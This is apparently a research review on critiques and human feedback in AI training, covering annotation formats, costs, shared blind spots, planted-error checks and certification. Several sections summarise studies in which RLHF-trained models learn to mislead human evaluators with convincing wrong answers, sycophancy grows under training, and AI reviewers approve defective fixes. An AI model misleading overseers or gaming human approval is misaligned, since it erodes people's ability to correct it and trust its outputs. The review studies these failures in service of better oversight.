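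Comparisons fail when neither answer looks wrong to the annotator. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the researchers collected pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

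Critiques from a model didn't help significantly. The researchers had to generate many solutions to each hard problem before they found one that passed, but they generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version, and current models are far better at programming. The result still shows a limit of critiques, since the critic has to understand the code to write a useful one. Annotators who only choose between solutions need to understand the code too, though their choices can hide that they don't.

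Critiques can improve a comparison if they contain something the annotator would have missed. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave people critiques while they compared summaries. The researchers treated the combined judgement of five people without critiques as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single annotator's choices significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the researchers' 2022 model gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

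This test may understate the benefit. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five people had missed, an annotator who took it into account would have been marked wrong. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect took too much labelling, so the evidence is weak. But it suggests that having one person search for flaws and another read the findings before choosing may be useful. The second person can also check whether a reported flaw occurs in the other answer.

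### Whether giving reasons spoils a choice

Many annotation projects ask people to explain their choices. Some psychological research suggests that this could make the choices worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not.

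In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Evaluating every attribute resembles scoring answers on a rubric, so the same effect might be one reason rubrics did worse than comparisons in *JudgmentBench*.

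Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without being prompted to deliberate. They concede that an opinion formed after reflection might be better informed, but in their research, people who had deliberated were less satisfied with their choices. They also argue that a reason can change someone's mind just because it is easy to think of. An annotator might likewise prefer the clearer of two answers but choose the other because "it has more detail" is easier to write than an explanation of why the first is clearer.

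The jam study had only 49 participants, so it is weak evidence by itself. Other psychologists, including Halberstadt and Levine in 1999 and Johnson and Raab in 2003, reported that deliberation also lowered the quality of judgements in sport. These experiments support the general idea, but they used different tasks, so they don't show whether the jam result would hold in a larger repeat of the study.

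The effect may not extend to factual errors. An annotator who has to justify calling a date wrong may look it up, which isn't possible for the taste of jam. If analysis generally spoiled judgement, one would expect lower agreement in the translation study when translators marked errors and the researchers derived a verdict from them than when translators only ranked. Agreement was higher. However, higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and the verdicts were also calculated differently in the two formats. Asking for reasons probably does more harm when two answers differ in tone or style.

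Developers can guard against the problem by recording the choice before asking for reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual annotators, people explained their judgements aloud only after making them. The annotators for CH-Wang and colleagues highlighted passages before choosing, so the highlighting could have improved or worsened their choices. Researchers could test the effect by randomly varying the order on pairs in which one answer has a planted error.

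### What each format costs

How much longer a comparison takes with a critique depends mainly on how long the annotator would have spent reading anyway. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, 21 people judged 100 items each for helpfulness and another 100 for harmlessness. A judgement took about 57 seconds on average, and explaining it took another 275 to 308 seconds. Each item therefore took about six times as long with an explanation, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues found an increase of only 9%.

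Annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues ticked boxes while reading, which is quicker than going back over a finished judgement aloud, as annotators did in *PERSONAJUDGE*. The long answers and source documents in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues also made choosing slow, so the extra work was small by comparison. *PERSONAJUDGE* excluded long pauses from the time for judgements but counted the full length of the recordings, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. In ten hours, an annotator could make about 630 plain judgements or 100 with spoken reasons at the speeds in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and 86 plain comparisons or 79 with highlighted passages at the speeds measured by CH-Wang and colleagues.

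Comparing two items is not always quicker than rating one. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving from comparisons when eight people judged image captions. The paper's explanation is that a rating took only about ten seconds, much of it spent reading, and a comparison roughly doubles the reading. Comparisons probably save more time when the judgement is difficult and the text is short.

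A project may also need many more comparisons than ratings. The painting experts gave 3,750 scores but made 45,900 comparisons, about 12 for every score, even though the researchers used only half of the possible pairs. The price of one judgement can therefore be a misleading guide to the total cost, although fewer comparisons would have been enough for a rough ranking.

Critics can save time by checking only part of an answer. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts took 239 seconds to judge a medical answer as a whole and 460 seconds to judge it sentence by sentence. Judging three sampled sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer and gave the same level of agreement as judging every sentence. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how good a system is, but it misses errors in the sentences that aren't sampled, so it is poorly suited to finding everything wrong with one answer.

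A developer who wants to correct answers cares more about the cost of finding each serious flaw, but hardly any studies report it. For summaries, annotator time gives a rough estimate. In an early run by Saunders and colleagues, annotators spent an average of 6.27 minutes per answer and wrote 0.74 criticisms, or one every 8.5 minutes. With eight suggestions from a model, they took the same time but submitted 1.31 criticisms, or one every 4.8 minutes.

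Many of those criticisms were minor. In a later experiment with misleading summaries, annotators found 27% of the hidden flaws on their own and 45% with suggestions. If they worked at the same speed as before, each flaw they found took about 23 minutes of work without suggestions (6.27 / 0.27) and about 14 minutes with them. These flaws are a fair stand-in for serious ones because annotators had aimed to make them severe, but both figures are uncertain because they combine two experiments.

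The table converts all times to minutes. They are averages except where it gives a median.

| Task | Source | Minutes per item | Minutes per serious flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a chatbot's reply | *PERSONAJUDGE* | 0.9–1.0 | Names no flaw |
| Judge it and explain aloud | *PERSONAJUDGE* | 5.5–6.1 | No data |
| Compare two answers | *JudgmentBench* | 1.9 (median) | Names no flaw |
| Score an answer on a rubric | *JudgmentBench* | 4.7 (median) | No data |
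| Compare two long answers | CH-Wang and colleagues | 7.0 per pair | Names no flaw |
| Highlight passages in both, then compare | CH-Wang and colleagues | 7.6 per pair | No data |
| Judge a medical answer as a whole | *CQA-Eval* | 4.0 | No data |
| Judge it sentence by sentence | *CQA-Eval* | 7.7 | No data |
| Critique a summary | Saunders and colleagues | 6.3 | About 23 (estimate) |
| Critique it with model suggestions | Saunders and colleagues | 6.3 | About 14 (estimate) |
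| Review a short program | McAleese and colleagues | About 50 (median) | No data |
| Mark errors in translations side by side | Song and colleagues | No data | No data |

The rows come from different tasks, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. For code, the missing figure depends on how many planted bugs the contractors caught, which McAleese and colleagues show only in a chart. For highlighted passages, the times work out to one complaint every 48 seconds, but nobody checked how many of the complaints were correct or serious. The most useful missing figures are for marking errors side by side, the format with the highest agreement in the translation study. To get them, researchers would have to time annotators on pairs of answers with known serious flaws, including some shared by both answers.

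## What missed flaws do to training and oversight

When a critic overlooks a flaw, the person who asked the question gets a worse answer than necessary. If a developer trains a model on the critique, the miss can also affect the model's answers to other people. Nobody can mark the miss in the data because it hasn't been noticed.

### Silence as approval

Saunders and colleagues required annotators to write at least one criticism of any answer they rated below the top score of 7. They labelled answers that drew no criticism as flawless and all others as flawed. When an annotator improved an answer in several steps, they also assumed that the final version had no flaws. They trained their model on these labels to predict whether an answer is flawed, and used its predictions to choose between answers. If an annotator missed every flaw in an answer, the model was therefore trained to predict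 that the answer had none.

Their experiment with suggestions gives a rough idea of how many labels would be wrong under this rule. Annotators working alone criticised 54% of the model-written summaries, while annotators with suggestions criticised 78% of the same summaries. The rule would label as flawless the 46 of every 100 summaries that the first group didn't criticise, but the second group criticised at least 24 of those 46. If all these criticisms were right, more than half of the "flawless" labels would be wrong. Some of the criticisms were minor or mistaken, so the true share may be lower, but the second group must also have missed some flaws, which would raise it.

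The rule also makes progress hard to measure. Annotators found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of answers from the weakest model Saunders and colleagues tested, and in over 30% of those from the strongest. The strongest model may have made fewer mistakes, or mistakes that were harder to notice, and the label is the same in either case.

### Gaps that a model critic inherits

Saunders and colleagues trained their model critic to imitate criticisms written by people. They acknowledge that the model is unlikely to write a criticism that none of their annotators would have written. It still helped annotators from the same pool, presumably because it had learned from all of them and each overlooks flaws that others notice. Imitation can therefore help with flaws that only some annotators miss, but not with flaws that they all miss.

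McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT differently. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same code, which usually contained a bug that contractors had inserted, and the model learned to write critiques that ranked highly. It also learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. The researchers don't explain why, but a comment about a rare type of error would seldom have matched the inserted bug, and raters could easily have taken it for a nitpick. These omissions came from the contractors' choice of bugs to insert, rather than from bugs they had overlooked.

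An answer can also be flawed when a model critic finds nothing wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling which summaries were flawed than at naming the flaws, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. The models may have recognised flawed summaries partly from clues such as a careless annotator's writing style. McAleese and colleagues found that critics can also catch flaws that a detection model misses. They trained separate models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the best detection model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

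### Random and systematic misses

A miss does less harm if the next critic has a fair chance of catching the same flaw. Over thousands of answers, those with the flaw will draw more complaints than those without it, so training will still discourage it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a theoretical discussion of how to supervise AI with fallible human judges, draws this distinction between noise in people's answers, which asking often enough can overcome, and systematic error, which it treats as a further problem.

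Suppose a model answers questions about cleaning with bleach. Of its answers, 40% contradict themselves and 40% leave out the warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners, and the two flaws occur independently. In each round of training, the developer keeps the answers that drew no complaint and trains the model to produce more like them. If critics report a flaw with probability *p*, and the new model makes each kind of answer as often as it appears among those kept, then

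odds of the flaw after *k* rounds = initial odds × (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table compares two groups of critics. At the start, both find 27% of the flaws on average.

| | Critics report each flaw 27% of the time | Critics report contradictions 54% of the time and missing warnings never |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions, at the start | 40% | 40% |
| Contradictions, after ten rounds | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Missing warnings, at the start | 40% | 40% |
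| Missing warnings, after ten rounds | 2.8% | 40% |
| Answers without complaints, at the start | 80% | 78% |
| Answers without complaints, after ten rounds | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |

With the first group, both flaws nearly disappear, even though critics miss each of them almost three times out of four. With the second group, training removes the contradictions but leaves the missing warnings as common as before. The developer would think the second model was slightly better because critics complain about it less. Hiring more critics with the same blind spot would remove the contradictions faster but would not reduce the missing warnings.

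Training can also make the hidden flaw more common without any critic intending it. Suppose critics say that one in ten answers with the warning is too long, and never object when the warning is missing. After ten rounds, 66% of answers would lack the warning.

Real training is messier than this filter, but developers create the same pressure whenever they reward answers that people don't criticise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that this pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among the kinds that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers' experience with colleagues' work would be of little help in spotting them.

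### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, now long obsolete, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People then judged whether the answers and programs were correct, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

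Nobody rated answers during training. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one based on human judgements of arguments like these and the other on human judgements of general chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because they had noticed that people usually write only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | Wrong answers that people accepted after training |
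|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained with the first reward, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. On programs, people spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

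The programming results resemble the example with two flaws. Evaluators often first looked for code that would fail on extreme inputs, such as a program that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and a wrong program could pass all of those tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often.

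Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this setup. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check it. The question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to determine the correct answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The programming model often saw only part of the problem, and a tight length limit may have pushed it towards dense, unreadable code.

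Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on questions with the general reward, this time with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They no longer saw what they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls. But a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Only people's verdicts would reveal that, and they did not repeat the human part of the study.

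Their critique makes the numbers in the table unreliable as estimates of what ordinary training does. It also suggests that the danger is greatest when the model can't find the right answer. The only answers that escape criticism are then convincing wrong ones, and training will favour those. In the bleach example, the model could always produce a flawless answer, so it could remove one flaw without adding another. Developers can avoid cutting off passages, but they will still sometimes train models on problems that are too hard for them.

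There is better evidence that training can amplify a bias many people share. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which a bias in preference data changes a model's behaviour.

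Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgements. None of this research trained a model on written critiques. Wen and colleagues' evaluators gave only a verdict and their confidence in it. The researchers suggest testing whether more detailed feedback is harder to exploit. It might be, because critics have to examine particular claims, but they still can't report flaws they don't notice.

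### Training reviewers and adding experts

Training critics is an obvious remedy, and medical journals have tested it most. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined five comparisons covering 616 reviewers. The training included workshops, study material, feedback from editors and advice from a mentor. Overall, it had no clear effect on review quality, though the results varied widely between trials.

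Cochrane's later review reached a similar conclusion about overall quality. Its only evidence that training helps reviewers find errors came from the BMJ trial, in which even the trained reviewers missed almost two thirds of the planted errors in the last paper.

Longer courses may work better. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, studied doctoral students who took an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, the students reviewed real submissions to the BMJ with an experienced mentor. Editors who didn't know which reviews came from before the course rated the later ones 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice outside the course. The editors rated the overall quality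 of each review, which may not reflect how many errors the reviewer caught.

The students' confidence in reviewing rose from 2.5 to 3.9, also on a five-point scale. The two scales measure different things, but a developer should be wary of using annotators' confidence as evidence that a course has worked.

There is better evidence for adding an expert reviewer. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials in which a Spanish medical journal sent some manuscripts to an additional statistical reviewer. Those manuscripts ended up 0.58 standard deviations higher in quality (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). The trials covered only 105 manuscripts, and in one of them the researchers analysed just 43 of the original 82. The comparison group didn't get an additional reviewer, so an extra generalist might have produced part of the gain.

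Still, the result makes sense, since a statistician can recognise flaws that the usual reviewers all tend to miss. Most of the training in these trials taught reviewers how to review, and a one-day workshop can't replace years of studying statistics. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be having a chemist check some of the answers about bleach, rather than teaching every annotator to write better comments. The chemist could show that the warning is often missing without reading every answer.

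### Planted errors as routine checks

Developers already check annotators' work, but mostly against the work of other annotators. Saunders and colleagues gave about 5% of tasks to ten people and compared their rankings. When contractors rated critiques for McAleese and colleagues, a more experienced coworker checked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. These checks can catch careless annotators, but not flaws that both the annotator and the checker miss.

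Planted errors can reveal which flaws annotators miss, because the developer knows where the errors are. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes a similar test for scientific reviewers, using prepared manuscripts to measure how well they identify problems. None of the 22 trials that Bruce and colleagues found tested whether this improves reviews. Two used planted errors, but only to measure the effect of something else. So there is good reason to think planted errors reveal blind spots, but little evidence that checking annotators this way makes them more thorough.

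Grading individual annotators with planted errors takes a lot of time. With 20 planted errors, an annotator's measured recall has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish an average annotator from a fairly good one. Those 20 checks would take each annotator almost 17 hours at the 50 minutes per program that McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed.

A small test can reveal a blind spot that annotators share. Suppose a developer removes the warning from one answer about bleach and gives that answer to 20 annotators. If each had a 27% chance of noticing the omission, the probability that all 20 would miss it would be 0.2%. So if nobody mentions it, the developer can be fairly sure that the annotators rarely notice this omission, and should stop treating their silence about it as approval. The developer should also keep the altered answer out of the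 training data.

This works only for flaws that somebody thinks of planting. If the developer doesn't know about the danger either, the check won't include it. Experts can also help by suggesting flaws to plant.

### Whether people check a model's suggestions

Model critics can point out flaws that people would miss on their own, as the experiments on summaries and code showed. The usual plan is for the model to suggest flaws and a person to verify them, which should be easier than finding them. This plan depends on the person actually checking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

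Acceptance rates alone can't show whether this happens. Saunders and colleagues' annotators saw up to eight suggestions per summary and submitted fewer than two criticisms on average, so they must have passed over most of the suggestions. They may not have been careless, then, even though they reworded only 15.3% of the suggestions they used.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, which could mean that most of the issues were real or that the developers accepted them without checking. Their focus on the code that the automatic review had highlighted is stronger evidence of a problem, because they may have overlooked other parts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment and reports that developers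 found more low-severity issues with the model's help, but not more high-severity ones.

A better test is to see what people do when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on judgements of whether statements are factually correct. Raters who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse on the model's mistakes than raters with no help, evidently because they accepted some wrong verdicts they would not have reached alone.

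Two other kinds of help, search results alone and a pair of opposing arguments from the model, did not mislead raters. But neither made raters more accurate when the model was right, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both. The experiment found no kind of help that raters used when it was right and rejected when it was wrong.

If people accept suggestions without checking, a model critic can turn random misses into systematic ones. Five independent annotators who each notice 27% of flaws could find up to 79% between them. Suppose all five see the same suggestions, which cover 45% of the flaws, and they accept the correct ones and add nothing. Each annotator then finds more than before, but the five together find only 45%. McAleese and colleagues raise the same concern, noting that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases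 could make training worse.

Model critics have biases. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) investigates how models' wrong approvals concentrate on particular types of bug. If all annotators rely on the same model, the types of bug it tends to miss are likely to remain in the training data.

Developers could ask annotators to write their own comments before seeing any suggestions, which would keep at least some of their misses independent of the suggestions. They could also plant false suggestions among the real ones to test whether annotators check them. An annotator who accepts 90% of the real suggestions is checking them if they accept only 10% of the false ones, but not if they accept 90% of those too.

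### Improving an answer and certifying it

Many critiques don't need to be complete. If a friend points out one wrong date in a draft, fixing it improves the draft even if four other errors remain. Scheurer and colleagues' success with only 100 pieces of written feedback suggests that models can also learn from a few useful comments. When a critique is used to improve an answer, precision matters more than recall, because a false alarm can make the answer worse, while a missed flaw leaves it unchanged.

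Saunders and colleagues tested whether a single criticism helps models revise answers. Larger models did better with a criticism than without one, but only if the criticism was good, meaning that the model had written several and chosen the one it rated most helpful. Small models barely improved their answers either way. Producing and rating several criticisms also took extra computation, and writing several revisions without a criticism and keeping the best one may have worked even better. Good criticisms can therefore improve an answer without being complete, but they aren't always the most efficient way to do it.

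Certifying that an answer is safe is harder than improving it, because the critic has to find every flaw. Suppose an answer has five flaws and a critic has an independent 27% chance of noticing each one. The critic has a 79% chance of finding at least one flaw, so the critique will probably help someone improve the answer. The chance of finding all five is about 1 in 700. Even a critic who notices 90% of flaws would find all five only 59% of the time.

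A developer can also improve an answer in several rounds, fixing whatever one critic reports and then asking another critic to review the result. This gradually removes flaws that critics miss at random, but not flaws that critics never notice, so the last critique will report no flaws whether or not one of these remains.

A critic may name the right flaw and still approve the answer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested how models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed proposed software fixes, some of which looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A developer who recorded only the verdicts would have let all 28 through, even though a programmer could have used the comments in those 16 reviews to repair the code.

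Anyone who wants to certify an answer because its critique contains no serious complaints therefore needs to know how often the critic catches each kind of flaw that would make the answer unsafe. A developer could measure this for missing bleach warnings by planting such errors, but measuring it for AI safety research may be much harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that even individually correct results can add up to an overconfident safety assessment. If several results share the same undetected error, their agreement makes the conclusion look better supported than it is.
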